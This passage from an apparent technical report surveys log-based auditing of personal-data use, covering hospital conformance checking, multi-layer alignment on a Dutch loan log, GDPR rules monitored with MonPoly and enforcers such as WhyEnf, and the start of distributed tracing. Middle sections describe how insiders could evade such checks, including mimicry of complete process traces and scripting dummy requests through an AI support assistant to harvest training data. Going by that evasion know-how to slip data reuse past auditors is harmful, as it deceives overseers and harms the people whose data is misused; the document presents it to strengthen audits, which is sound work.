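Missing entries can produce false alarms. Suppose the GP had referred Jane by phone and never entered the referral. Bob's legitimate examination on 14 March would then have failed the conformance check for the same reason as his dishonest one in April. Petković and colleagues acknowledge that logs don't capture such conversations and leave the handling of partial logs to future work.

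### Purpose labels in real hospitals

The assumption about labels is probably the hardest to meet. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* describes the audit log of Epic, an electronic health record system. Each event lists a worker, a patient, an action and a time. In the published example, one worker produces six events, such as opening the medications tab, in about eight minutes. An analyst could add the worker's role from staff records, but would have to guess the task and the case.

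Some record systems, including DocuLive, which Petković and colleagues mention, require users to give a reason for access and store it in the log. The person being audited therefore supplies the label. This still works for catching Bob, whose false label contradicted the rest of the log, but it works less well if staff routinely pick the first option on the list.

Many hospitals let staff override the access rules in an emergency, a procedure known as "breaking the glass", and check the log afterwards. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) found that staff in one hospital's log used such overrides too often for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records,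 and about 45% of users did so. If genuine emergencies also depart from the process model, a yes-or-no check will raise more alarms than the auditor can review.

Banescu and Zannone (2011), in *Measuring Privacy Compliance with Process Specifications*, therefore argued for measuring how severe an infringement is, since existing metrics usually treated all deviations alike. *Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) describes a different method, applied to a real log from the Academic Medical Center, a large Dutch hospital. It builds a profile of how each user breaks the glass and compares it with those of the user's peers. Experts at the hospital found the results useful for investigating suspicious behaviour. The method needs no model of treatment, and it might well have flagged Bob for opening so many records in an afternoon. But if all the cardiologists recruited for their trials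 this way, Bob's profile would look normal.

### Reading too much during a permitted task

One task usually takes several actions. While examining Jane, Bob may open her history, her medication and her old scans, and each action adds a log entry. Petković and colleagues didn't want hospitals to have to list the permitted actions for every task, so the algorithm accepts any action while its task is active. They recommend combining it with ordinary access control, which would keep Bob out of sections that his role may not see.

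He can read anything in those sections. If he read 20 years of unrelated notes when two scans would have answered his question, the trace would still replay perfectly.

During Jane's examination, Bob could also open the record of another patient, David, under Jane's case number, and both checks would pass. The algorithm compares only an entry's role, task and status with the model and ignores its object, while the access rule covers the clinical section of every patient's record.

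Petković and colleagues recognise that a user might borrow an existing case, but argue that this works only in "very restricted time windows". One of the windows in their own example lasts more than nine days. The radiologist filed Jane's scan on 20 March, and Bob looked at it on 30 March. His examination task was a reachable next step in HT-1 throughout that time, so an entry with that label would have replayed at any moment. The window had closed by the afternoon of the trial search because the GP had discharged Jane.

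A rule that all entries in a case must concern the same patient would prevent this kind of borrowing. An AI support assistant would need a similar rule that each request may retrieve only the orders of the customer who sent it. Neither rule would prevent the reading of more data than necessary about the right person. *Linking data and process perspectives for conformance analysis* (Alizadeh, Lu and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm that checks data use and process steps together, because checking them separately can miss or misdiagnose incidents. This check requires somebody to specify which data each task needs, which the 2011 method does not.

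### Valid traces with another purpose

A trace can fit the treatment process even though the person acted for a purpose other than treatment. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) defines an action as being for a purpose if the person takes it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. The paper tests this definition in a survey with 187 usable responses. Of the respondents, 98% said that an action was for a purpose if somebody planned it for that purpose but it failed, and 74% said that an action was not for a purpose if it served that purpose without being planned for it.

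Logs record actions but not the plans behind them, so an auditor can't always tell what an action was for. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The physician takes an X-ray, sends the patient's record to the practice and then makes a diagnosis. In their model, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. If it was enough and the physician sent the record anyway, treatment can't explain the transfer, and the auditor has found a violation. If it wasn't enough, sending the record was best for both the patient and the physician's profit, so the auditor can't tell which purpose the physician had.

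They say the physician in the second situation has "tenable deniability", and no analysis of the log can settle the matter. They consider it practically impossible to prove compliance in any realistic case. An auditor can establish at most that people's behavior was consistent with following the rule.

The replay algorithm would do worse on this example. If the process model lists sending the record as an optional step, both traces fit it. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know whether the patient's first X-ray was clear, which the order of steps doesn't show.

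Tschantz and colleagues aren't much troubled by a hidden motive, since the physician is still doing the right things, but this is less reassuring when the second purpose requires only information that the person already has. Bob had read Jane's clinical record twice in March for good medical reasons. He could have remembered her condition and put her on the list of trial candidates without opening the record again. HT-1 would still be valid, HT-11 would not exist, and writing the list is a normal step in the trial. An AI system can reuse data in the same way if it keeps a copy from a permitted retrieval and later adds it to a training set. To detect this, auditors would need the log to record either the copying or the training job's access to the copy.

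### Imitating a legitimate process

Bob's mistake was to create a treatment case with a single entry. He might have avoided detection by producing all the entries of a real treatment, which Petković and colleagues call a mimicry attack. They argue that he would need accomplices to do this, because a treatment includes tasks for several roles and Bob can log in only as a cardiologist.

The argument holds if Bob acts alone, but he could avoid detection with one accomplice. If a GP had logged an examination and a referral under HT-11, Bob's entry would have been a valid next step, and the algorithm would have accepted the unfinished case. A GP could imitate a complete treatment alone, because the paper's process allows a GP to examine, diagnose, prescribe and discharge without involving anyone else. The main deterrent is that the GP would have to write a false diagnosis and prescription into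 a patient's record, where the patient or another doctor might notice them.

An AI pipeline can lose all the protection that roles provide, because a company may well run the whole pipeline under a single service account, a login that software uses instead of a person. The online shop's support assistant would then run all six of its documented steps as the same user in the same role. Checking the role field could not reveal a violation, because the field would match at every step.

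Suppose a developer at the shop wants the orders of 50,000 customers to train the recommendation model. The simplest way is to write a script that calls the order lookup 50,000 times. If each call gets a new case number, every trace is a single "retrieve order" event with no request before it. Replay would reject all of them, just as it rejected HT-11. So the method is still good at catching careless reuse, which may be the most common kind.

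But the developer could send a dummy message through the assistant for each customer and save the order when it arrives. Each trace would contain all six steps in the right order, so all 50,000 would replay. A doctor would have to invent 50,000 treatments, whereas a script could send the messages with only some computing time. A developer who can write to the log directly doesn't need to run the steps.

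The imitation may be accidental. Bob had to choose a false purpose, but software often fills in such fields automatically. If the order lookup was written for the support assistant, it may label every call "customer support". Another team could reuse the function for training and mislabel thousands of accesses without knowing that the label exists.

Giving each step its own service account would help only if different people control the accounts. A developer who can change the code of all six services can still produce a complete trace alone. The equivalent of the hospital's separate roles is a rule that nobody can change both the pipeline and its log without a second person's approval.

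An auditor can also look for records of the work that the service account doesn't control. If the log shows 58,000 answered requests on a day when the shop's email provider delivered 8,000 replies to customers, most of those requests need another explanation.

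## Loan applications: aligning process steps, data operations and roles

In *Detecting Complex Anomalous Behaviors in Business Processes*, Mozafari Mehr, de Carvalho and van Dongen (2023) describe a multi-layer alignment that matches process steps, data operations and roles in a single search and lists every mismatch. The hospital algorithm, by contrast, ignores what a person read and stops at the first entry it can't explain. They ran the multi-layer alignment on a log of 26,053 loan applications at a Dutch financial institution. The paper doesn't cover AI, but a lender that scores applicants with AI would need to check the same three things.

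Comparing only the names and order of steps misses a lot in lending. *Aligning Event Logs and Process Models for Multi-Perspective Conformance Checking* (de Leoni and van der Aalst, 2013) describes an invented credit request with three violations that a check of the order alone does not find. An employee without the required role verified the customer's finances, the customer renegotiated 11 days after the assessment although the limit was seven, and the lender opened the loan after a negative decision.

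### Three models in one net

The documentation has to supply a process model, a data model and a role model. Mozafari Mehr and colleagues explain the method with a small example, in which activities A to D must happen in that order:

| Activity | Role | Data operations |
|---|---|---|
| A | R1 | Read *x* (mandatory, repeatable); update *y* (optional, once) |
| B | R2 | Update *z* (mandatory, once) |
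| C | R2 | Update *k* (mandatory, once) |
| D | R2 | Read *x* and *y* (mandatory, once) |

Employee u1 has role R1, and employee u2 has role R2.

To join the process and data models, the software splits each activity into a start transition and a complete transition and puts the activity's data operations between them. When activity A starts, one token appears in front of "read *x*" and another in front of "update *y*". A can complete only when there is a token behind each operation, so somebody has to read *x* first. Updating *y* is optional, so a silent transition can move the token past it. Another silent transition can move the token back to the front of "read *x*" so that the employee can read *x* again. The result is an ordinary Petri net that includes the rules about data use and has roles as labels on its transitions.

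Two more nets come from the log of one case. The first contains the start and complete events of the activities, and the second contains the recorded data operations. If two activity events have the same timestamp, the first net leaves them unordered, which avoids some false alarms. The software then adds a linking transition wherever a recorded event has the same name as a step in the model. Firing one of these transitions is a synchronous move.

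### Which activity a data operation belongs to

A database log may show that u1 updated *z* at 10:14 without showing why. The method assigns the update to an activity if two conditions hold:

- The same person performed the activity and the data operation.
- The operation took place between the activity's start and its completion.

The net enforces these conditions with a "context place", which holds a token only while the activity is open. A data operation can match the model only if the right context place has a token.

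In the hospital log, Bob supplied the purpose label himself. Here the software infers the purpose from who acted and when, so a false label wouldn't help him. He would have to open a suitable activity and read the data while that activity was open. If a clerk takes three days to validate an application, a repeatable read can match at any time during those three days.

The conditions also require a time window for each activity, but the support assistant's log has only one time per event. Someone would have to add start and completion times before this method could match any data operation to an activity.

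Suppose the lender copies the addresses from all its applications to train a model, and the database logs every read under the right application number. If the copying job has its own account, no open activity has the same actor, so each read appears as an unexpected operation. This is a clear improvement on the hospital algorithm, which needs the log to assign each read to a task. But if the job shares an account with the software that validates applications, a read during an open validation counts as unexpected only if the data model doesn't let validation read addresses, or doesn't let it read them again.

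### Finding the cheapest alignment

Each move has a cost:

- 2 for a recorded event or operation that the model does not allow, or for a required step that is missing from the log
- 1 for a match in which the person had the wrong role
- 0 for a match in which the person had the right role

In the example, u1 performs A, B, C and an undocumented activity F. The data log contains three operations by u1, on *x*, *z* and an undocumented field *m*.

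The software looks for the cheapest alignment with A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A state of the search is a position of the tokens in all three nets. The search begins with one token at the start of each net and ends when all three tokens have reached their last places. Each move leads to a new state. For a state *v*, the algorithm calculates

*f*(*v*) = *g*(*v*) + *h*(*v*)

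where *g* is the cost so far and *h* is an estimate of the cost still to come. It always continues from the state with the lowest *f*. If *h* never overestimates, the first complete alignment that the algorithm selects this way is the cheapest.

At the start of A, the software can match the recorded event with the model at no cost. At the start of B, a match costs 1 because u1 has the wrong role. Without a match, the recorded event and the model's step would cost 2 each, so 4 together. The cheapest alignment therefore treats B as the right step performed by the wrong person. The full list of deviations is:

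| Deviation | Moves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| u1 starts and completes B and C with the wrong role | 4 | 4 |
| u1 updates *z* with the wrong role | 1 | 1 |
| The mandatory data operations of C and D are missing | 2 | 4 |
| The start and completion of D are missing | 2 | 4 |
| F starts and completes but is not in the model | 2 | 4 |
| u1 performs an unexpected operation on *m* | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 19 |

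Nobody updated *y* either, but the silent transition makes this free.

The total of 19 doesn't measure harm any better than fitness does. Skipping D adds 6 to the total because its start, completion and mandatory read all count. If *m* held the customer's medical history, the unexpected operation on it could be the most serious item in the table, but it would still add only 2.

### The loan log

The lender's log comes from the BPI Challenge 2017, a process-mining competition. Mozafari Mehr and colleagues split it into a process log with 301,709 workflow events and a data log with 256,767 operations. A total of 146 "resources", including employees and software, did the work. The process model covers receiving applications, negotiating offers, validating documents and detecting potential fraud. Its three roles are clerk, fraud analyst and manager. A manager may do everything a clerk may do.

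These were the ten most frequent anomalies:

| Anomaly | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Skipped the mandatory update of the "offer cancelled" flag | 40,869 |
| Unexpectedly updated the "offer returned" flag | 18,291 |
| Unexpectedly read an offer number | 11,874 |
| Unexpectedly created an offer number | 11,874 |
| Unexpectedly read an address and email address | 9,640 |
| Skipped the mandatory creation of an application number | 9,354 |
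| Unexpectedly updated the "offer cancelled" flag | 5,624 |
| Unexpectedly completed a call about incomplete files | 2,565 |
| Skipped the aborting of a call about incomplete files | 1,919 |
| Unexpectedly read an email address | 1,874 |

The software can also show which activity each anomaly belongs to. Of the 40,869 skipped updates, 16,735 belong to aborted validations, 16,184 to aborted calls after an offer and 7,950 to cancelled applications. Checking either log alone would have missed them, because the data log has no entry for an update that never happened and the process log would have shown only the three activities.

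It is much less clear that the lender did anything wrong. Mozafari Mehr and colleagues based the data model on domain knowledge, and it requires an update of the "offer cancelled" flag whenever someone aborts a validation. But a validation might stop because documents are missing while the offer remains open. The data model would then be wrong, because there would be no cancellation to record. Some of the cases might instead be late updates, since the same flag also had 5,624 unexpected updates. If the system sets the flag shortly after the activity closes, one update counts as both a skipped operation and an unexpected one.

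For an audit of personal data, the 11,514 unexpected reads of addresses and email addresses (counting both rows) look most worrying. That total is close to the 11,874 unexpected offer numbers, and the data model allows only one new offer number each time an application is accepted. Many customers probably received a second offer, and the lender looked up their contact details again to send it. If so, the one-offer limit in the data model explains thousands of the apparent privacy violations.

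The test therefore shows that the method can process a real log of this size and trace its findings to activities, roles and users. Because nobody had labelled the true violations, the test doesn't show how many findings are correct or how many violations the method missed. In *Multi-perspective Conformance Checking*, Mozafari Mehr (2024) calls the work on real logs "exploratory experiments". Mozafari Mehr and colleagues left the question of whether business analysts find the results useful for future work.

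### Tests with planted violations

To measure accuracy, researchers need a log in which they know every violation, so they usually generate one. The same team's earlier paper, *Detecting Privacy, Data and Control-Flow Deviations in Business Processes* (2021), used logs generated by simulating a real-life process. Their journal paper, *Identifying the Context of Data Usage to Diagnose Privacy Issues* (2023), uses both synthetic and real logs. It also covers the case that matters most for purpose limitation, in which someone whose role permits access uses the data for a secondary or unclear purpose.

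Alizadeh and colleagues tested a related method in a detailed controlled experiment. Their software aligns the activities, then links each data operation to a move in that alignment. It checks whether the data model allows the operation for that activity and whether the process model allows the activity at that point. For example, a receptionist who reads a celebrity's medical history while admitting them performs a forbidden operation during a permitted activity. If a doctor fakes a consultation to copy records and sell them, the data operations are permitted, but nobody requested the consultation.

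The researchers simulated 10,000 hospital cases, with 96,994 activity events and 140,999 data operations. They planted six attack patterns, including the two above, and added or removed events at random. The attacks and the random noise each ranged from 0% to 20% across the test runs. The researchers measured precision, which here means the share of reported deviations that were real, and recall, the share of real deviations that the software reported.

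| How the software linked operations to activities | Precision and recall | Planted attacks found |
|---|---|---|
| By time and recorded purpose | 0.98–0.99 | 99% |
| By time only | 0.93–0.97 | 93–97% |

These results are probably close to the best the method can achieve. The simulator copied each operation's purpose from the activity that generated it, so every operation was labelled with the right activity. The planted attacks were the same scenarios the researchers had used to explain their categories of deviation. The normative model was exactly right because they had used it to generate the log. None of this would hold for an auditor who builds a model from a lender's documents.

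In the simulation run with 5% attacks and 10% noise, checking the data as well as the activities found 13,958 deviations that a check of the activities alone would have missed. On a real log of 145,800 Italian traffic fines, it found only 89 such deviations. Alizadeh and colleagues had extracted the data operations from the attributes of activities in the activity log, so they could link nearly every operation to an activity. Mozafari Mehr and colleagues also obtained both of their logs by splitting one file. If a clerk at the lender opened a customer's record without triggering an event in that file, neither log would show it. An auditor would do better to get the data log directly from the database.

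Some findings from the fines log were worth investigating. In 3,115 cases, someone added a penalty when the process model did not allow it. Four other increases in a fine could not be linked to any activity. Alizadeh and colleagues say these could be unauthorised changes or could just mean that the two logs were out of sync.

Better test data could help separate these explanations. Sommers (2025) proposes generating logs in which tags distinguish real deviations from recording errors. Researchers could then test whether an alignment attributes a missing event to an employee when the software failed to record it. The tags exist only because the data are synthetic, so researchers would still need to check a good result on a real system.

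### How the cost weights change the diagnosis

The alignment with the lowest penalty is often the most innocent explanation, so it can miss a violation that someone has tried to hide. Suppose the doctor's fake consultation overlaps with a genuine activity in which doctors may read the same records. Under the weights that Alizadeh and colleagues use, the penalty is 0 for linking the read to the genuine activity and 2 for linking it to the fake consultation. If the software can use only the time to make the link, it chooses the genuine activity and the read looks legitimate. In the run with 5% attacks, recall for this attack was 0.89 using only the time and 0.98 using the recorded purpose.

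The same-person condition in the multi-layer alignment would help if different people performed the two activities, but not with the doctor, who performed both, or with an AI pipeline that runs every step under one service account.

Raising a weight can even remove a violation from the results. Suppose a clerk carries out a fraud assessment, which only a fraud analyst may do in the loan model. With the default weights, matching its start and completion gives a total penalty of 2, and the alignment correctly shows the right step with the wrong role. An auditor who considers this serious might raise the penalty for a wrong role from 1 to 5. The match would then total 10, but two log moves and two model moves total only 8. The alignment with the lowest total would therefore show an unexpected fraud assessment and a missing one instead of the role violation. This happens whenever the wrong-role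 penalty is above 4, so it is safer to keep it low and sort the findings by seriousness afterwards.

The order of the search also matters, because a method that aligns the activities first may attribute a deviation to the data when the activity was wrong. For this reason, Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues proposed in 2016 to balance all the perspectives in one cost function. Alizadeh and colleagues align the activities first and acknowledge that a different alignment of the activities might have given a lower total cost. The multi-layer alignment avoids this problem by searching all the perspectives at once, but its result still depends on its weights.

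De Leoni and van der Aalst say that analysts have to set the costs for each process. *Constructing Probable Explanations of Nonconformity*, by Alizadeh, de Leoni and Zannone, suggests using past cases to work out which explanation of a deviation is most probable. Relying on past cases is a weakness in a data audit, because if employees have misused data for years, misuse that fits the usual pattern may look normal. A simpler precaution is to run the check with several sets of costs. Findings that appear only under one set need more evidence from outside the log.

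### Computing time

Adding a data layer makes the search much larger. An average application in the loan log has about 12 workflow events and 10 data operations. If both logs are in strict order, the search can be at any of 13 positions in the workflow log and 11 in the data log, which gives 143 combinations instead of 13. Each combination can also occur with many different states of the model. An AI agent's session with 200 events and 500 data operations would have 100,701 combinations. A* usually visits only some of them, but it visits more when a trace has many deviations.

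De Leoni and van der Aalst point out that finding an optimal alignment is NP-hard when the model includes conditions on data. This means no known method is fast for every case. Casas Ramos (2025), in *Efficient alignment-based conformance checking of procedural and declarative process models*, reports that existing techniques are slow on some large real-life processes and produce no result on others, and develops faster algorithms for such processes.

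Mozafari Mehr and colleagues give no running time for the loan log, but Alizadeh and colleagues give times for their simulated hospital, measured on a computer with a 3.4 GHz processor. Linking the data operations to the activities took at most 0.58 milliseconds per case when the software used the recorded purpose. When it used only time, linking took between 0.80 and 16.47 milliseconds, and the slowest run was the one with the most noise. These times exclude the alignment of the activities, which the software had already calculated. The estimate *h* also gave the search almost no guidance, because it multiplies the number of remaining data operations by the lowest possible penalty for handling one, which is practically zero.

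A lender could reduce the work by checking a sample of its applications, since each alignment covers only one case. But aligning cases separately also misses some violations. If the log shows the same clerk assessing two applications at the same moment, someone else may have been using the clerk's account, yet each case can look normal by itself. Sommers, Sidorova and van Dongen (2025) argue in *In System Alignments we Trust! Explainable Alignments via Projections* that alignments should take such interactions between objects and resources into account. To find these violations, an auditor has to align the cases together, which makes the search larger again.

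## Grant applications: checking GDPR rules on a real log

An auditor can avoid the slow search for alignments by testing a few separate rules instead of comparing each case with a complete process model. Arfelt, Basin and Debois wrote parts of the GDPR as such rules in *Monitoring the GDPR* (2019) and ran them on a log from the Dreyer Foundation, which awards grants to support the legal and architectural professions. The software checked the log almost instantly and reported 17 violations. The study doesn't involve AI, but its log, like many AI logs, wasn't designed to show what happened to personal data.

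### Two rules as formulas

The rules are formulas in metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means a formula can contain variables, which here stand for people and their data. "Temporal" means it can refer to earlier and later events, and "metric" means it can set time limits.

Article 6(1) of the GDPR allows an organisation to process personal data only with the person's consent or on another legal ground. With shortened names, the formula is

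use(*class*, *item*, *person*) IMPLIES ONCE (consent(*person*, *class*) OR legal-ground(*person*, *class*))

The class is a kind of data, such as "telephone number", and the item is one particular number. ONCE *φ* is true at a point in the log if *φ* is true there or at any earlier point. The monitoring program MonPoly tests the formula at every point and for all values of the variables. When someone's telephone number is used, MonPoly searches the log at that point and earlier for that person's consent, or another legal ground, covering telephone numbers. If it finds neither, it reports a violation.

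The rule for Article 17(1), the right to erasure, looks forward instead:

deletion-request(*class*, *item*, *person*) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30d] delete(*class*, *item*, *person*)

EVENTUALLY[0,30d] *φ* is true at time *t* if *φ* is true at some time *t*′ with 0 ≤ *t*′ − *t* ≤ 30 days. The law requires erasure "without undue delay", and the 30 days stand for its outer limit of one month. The formula must name the item because a traveller might ask an airline to delete his ex-wife as an emergency contact but keep his father. Deleting the father's number would not satisfy the request. A second formula for the same article forbids any use of an item after its deletion.

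### From log entries to GDPR actions

The foundation's log contains 12,151 events from 587 applications, recorded between December 2013 and June 2015. A caseworker screens each application, two to four reviewers assess it, and the board decides. Successful applicants then receive payments until the grant period ends.

None of the entries is called "use" or "consent", so Arfelt and colleagues wrote a table by hand that translates each type of entry into GDPR actions, and a program applied it to the whole log. These are some of the entries for application 63:

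| Date | Log entry | GDPR action |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2014 | Application received | Consent for application data |
| 13 March 2014 | Lawyer review | Use of application data |
| 16 April 2014 | Approve | Legal ground for account number |
| 26 June 2014 | Payout 1 | Use of account number |
| 3 May 2015 | Complete | Deletion of application data and account number |

The June payout passes the Article 6(1) rule because of the April approval. The January consent would not have been enough, since it covers only the application data.

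The translation depends on knowledge that is not in the log. Receiving an application counts as consent because applicants could not submit the form without ticking a consent box. Each application has exactly one applicant, so its number also identifies the applicant. This shortcut would often not work for an AI system's log, because one customer's message can contain data about several people.

Deletion is the weakest part of the translation. No entry in the table directly records an erasure. The translation counts "Complete" as a deletion because the foundation has no further reason to keep the data, and it also counts the notice that tells an applicant about a rejection. When Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2024) reused the log with nearly the same translation, their version contained 521 deletions. Those applications would pass the check even if they were all still in the foundation's database.

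### The 17 violations

| Rule | Violations | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful processing | 7 | The account number arrived before the foundation approved the application |
| Lawful processing | 1 | The foundation paid out money without a recorded decision |
| Erasure within 30 days | 8 | The applicant retracted the application, but no deletion followed |
| No use after deletion | 1 | An entry for the last payment came after the application was complete |

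The log predates the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, so the foundation had no duty to follow these rules. The table shows what the check would have reported if the law had already applied.

Arfelt and colleagues say that, by the letter of the GDPR, none of the findings is a false positive, because even an inconsequential mistake is a violation. This seems too strong. If the board approved the eighth payout and somebody forgot to record the decision, the foundation had a legal ground and only the record was missing. If the foundation made the last payment before the application was complete but logged it late, nobody used the account number after deletion.

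The eight retracted applications look more serious. Arfelt and colleagues conclude that the foundation had no process for deleting them, which they call a definite violation. But the table maps only completed and rejected applications to deletions, so a retracted application could hardly have passed the check. An auditor would need to check whether the eight applications were still in the database, and should check some of the "deleted" ones too.

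A rule also passes automatically if its trigger never appears in the log. The foundation's log has no entries for people asking to see their data, so the check can't detect violations of the rule that an organisation must answer such requests within 30 days. If the case-management system had not recorded retractions, the check would not have found the eight erasure violations either.

### Duties that escape the check

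Arfelt and colleagues wrote checkable rules for provisions in seven articles of the GDPR, covering lawful processing, withdrawal of consent, information for the people concerned, access, erasure, restriction and objection. They place purpose limitation (Article 5(1)(b)) and the duty to keep a record of processing (Article 30) among the provisions that do not directly describe system actions. They also exclude the rules on transfers outside the EU, although software could log those transfers.

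Leaving out purpose limitation has a large effect, because the "use" action has no field for a purpose. Suppose the foundation had trained a model on old applications to screen new ones. The training would pass the Article 6(1) rule because each application would have consent for its application data, even though applicants had agreed only to have the foundation consider their own application.

The translation table did bring one judgement about purpose into the check. Arfelt and colleagues reasoned that the foundation needs an account number only to pay a grant, so it has no legal ground to ask for one before approval. Seven of the eight violations of lawful processing were identified on that basis. An analyst can therefore test some purpose limits, but has to work out each one by hand from knowledge of the organisation.

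The logged legal ground is also only a claim that one exists, which MonPoly can find but a court might reject. An organisation could log a legal ground for every class of data on the day a customer registers, and that entry would satisfy ONCE for all later uses.

Two other principles can be written as formulas but not checked. Storage limitation forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, and data minimisation limits data to what the purpose requires:

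- Storage limitation: collect(*class*, *item*, *person*) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY delete(*class*, *item*, *person*)
- Data minimisation: collect(*class*, *item*, *person*) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY use(*class*, *item*, *person*)

Neither formula has a deadline. If the log ends today without a deletion, the deletion could still come tomorrow, so no finite log can prove a violation.

For storage limitation, an analyst can take the formula's deadline from the organisation's own documentation. The online shop's record of processing, for example, specifies erasure within 30 days of the request. A deadline helps less with data minimisation. An airline has a good reason to collect emergency contacts, even though it will almost never use them. The formula would report a violation for nearly every passenger, yet it would accept data that was used unnecessarily.

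### Rules compared with process models

Separate rules suit the foundation's work because much of it has no fixed order. An application may have two, three or four reviews, and a lawyer may finish before or after the other reviewers. A Petri net must allow for every variation, and each one the analyst forgets produces false alarms. The Article 6(1) rule allows the reviews in any order as long as consent came first.

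The disadvantage of checking against a list of rules is that an undeclared use passes unless a rule forbids it. If the foundation's log contained an entry called "Send to research partner", the analyst might translate it as a use of application data, which the applicant's consent would cover, or might assign it no GDPR action.

An analyst can close some of this gap with a general rule based on the documentation:

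use(*class*, *purpose*) IMPLIES declared(*class*, *purpose*)

This is the policy comparison from *On Purpose and by Necessity* applied to recorded events. The foundation's log doesn't give the purpose of each use of data, so it could not support the comparison.

Process models can include purposes too. In *Analysing Privacy Aspects of Business Processes Using Augmented Process Mining Results*, Weinreuter, Alpers and Take start with a Petri net that software has derived from a log, and add the types of data and their permitted purposes. In this kind of net, a step such as "ship goods" or "telemarketing" can fire with a customer's data only if its purpose is permitted. Their software builds the net but does not yet check a log against it. They tried it on small test data about vehicles, and it can't handle processes with loops.

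### From finding violations to preventing them

In *Enforcing the GDPR*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić (2023) used the same logic to stop violations before they happen. They also corrected two errors in the 2019 formulas. One formula did not link data to the person it came from, so any user's consent could justify using it. Another let an organisation override an objection by claiming the same legal ground again.

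The system runs web applications in an environment that gives each piece of data a user enters a unique tag, which follows the data through every calculation. Before an application outputs anything, it must state a purpose. The environment sends the purpose and the tags to a program called an enforcer, which blocks the output if the user has not consented to that purpose and the application has claimed no legal ground.

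This largely solves the problem of log coverage, because an application can't output personal data without creating an event. If the shop's support assistant ran in such an environment, the transcript export would appear in the log. But the application's developer chooses the purpose label and could mark the export as "service". Although consent now applies to a particular purpose, a claimed legal ground still covers the data for every purpose. Hublet and colleagues say software can't check whether such a claim is valid.

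The tags would cause a different problem if the shop trained an AI model in this environment, because every answer the model gave could carry the tags of all the customers in the training data. One customer could then block all of the model's answers by withdrawing consent, unless the shop had claimed a legal ground for using that customer's data.

Hublet and colleagues tested the system on a microblogging site, a conference manager and a health record manager. Requests took less than 75 milliseconds, except in stress tests with very large outputs. The articles that the system at least partly covers appear in 66% of the violations listed on a website that tracks GDPR fines. They call this figure a rough upper estimate of what the approach could cover. The system does not cover security, data minimisation or storage limitation.

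*Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, the 2024 paper that reused the foundation's log, introduces an enforcer called WhyEnf that can also act when a deadline approaches. If a customer requests deletion on day 10 and nothing happens, WhyEnf triggers the deletion on day 40. This meets the 30-day limit, but waiting until the last day hardly fits the GDPR's requirement to delete data "without undue delay".

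Hublet and colleagues found that WhyEnf could enforce all the rules they tried from the 2019 paper except data minimisation. To enforce the formula for that rule, WhyEnf would have to make the foundation use everything it collects or stop it from collecting anything. For storage limitation, they had to add a fixed deadline. WhyEnf kept up with the log at 400,000 times its original speed, with a maximum delay of 96 milliseconds.

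These results come from replaying the old log, because the researchers had no access to the foundation's system. They show that the method is fast enough, but not how it would affect the foundation's work. For example, WhyEnf would have blocked the payout that had no recorded decision. If the board had approved it and a caseworker had forgotten to enter the approval, the applicant would have had to wait for the money. In an audit, the same false alarm would only have taken up some of the auditor's time.

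A later enforcer, EnfGuard, supports all 39 rules in six benchmarks, compared with 17 for WhyEnf. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) reports that EnfGuard runs 1.5 to 30 times faster than WhyEnf on the GDPR rules. One benchmark uses a log of more than nine million events from a Nokia project that collected mobile phone data, which suggests that speed won't be the main obstacle for a busy AI system. But the GDPR benchmarks still use the Dreyer Foundation's log, so the evidence on GDPR rules has not broadened much since 2019. *Maris* (2025) applies the same logic and MonPoly to privacy rules in systems with several AI agents.

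### Who decides what the events mean

Faster software does not make the formulas legally correct. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, set four requirements for a formal version of a law:

- Software must be able to enforce it.
- The system must report all relevant actions and carry out the enforcer's commands.
- The formulas and events must reflect the law faithfully.
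- Legal and technical experts must both be able to understand it.

Only the first can be checked automatically. A trial of the approach on part of an existing collection of more than 900 GDPR formulas found several inaccuracies, but no legal experts took part.

Someone must also map the law's general terms to a particular system's events, as the hand-written table did for the foundation. Degelo (2025), in *Refinement of Legal Specifications in the Lex Programming Language*, proposes writing the general rules once and adding a short, separate description of how each system's events correspond to them. He applied this to the EU's ePrivacy Directive and the ticketing software Pretix. This approach would save work when several systems must follow the same law, and an auditor could review the mappings in one place.

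*Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to checking a system against its documentation. It describes a tool in which developers declare purposes in statements such as "We use your email address to display your profile" and assign a purpose to functions in the program. While the program runs, the tool tracks the purposes of all active functions. It allows access to personal data only if each of these purposes matches a declared one and the user has consented. In one example, a function that displays a profile also tries to read the user's subscriptions. The tool blocks the access because the policy allows subscriptions to be used only for recommending events.

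Sixty students built the same event platform by hand and with the tool. They needed 33% less time with the tool, and the applications they built with it were on average 64% less prone to privacy violations. If they used the tool second, practice may explain some of the gain.

For an AI system, the tool could block a training function that reads customers' orders for an undeclared purpose, if the developer has labelled the function correctly. Basin and colleagues say lawyers and system designers need to work together to link laws to system actions. They also leave data minimisation as an open problem, because software can't enforce it by observing individual runs of a program.

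## Microservices: comparing designed and recorded request paths

The enforcement tools in the Dreyer Foundation studies work only if a company writes or runs its software in a particular way. Many companies already collect detailed records of what their software does so engineers can find out why a request failed or took too long. If those records can serve as the event log, an auditor could check an AI product without anyone rebuilding it.

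AI products usually run as several programs, called services, that exchange messages over a network. Small services that each do one job are called microservices. According to *AI Trust OS* (2026), a single user request may pass through an application server, an embedding model (which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings), a vector database that stores those numbers, a language model and a logging platform. A different company may operate each of them. Each service's ordinary log covers only its own part of the request, so engineers use distributed tracing to join the parts.

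### Spans and parent links

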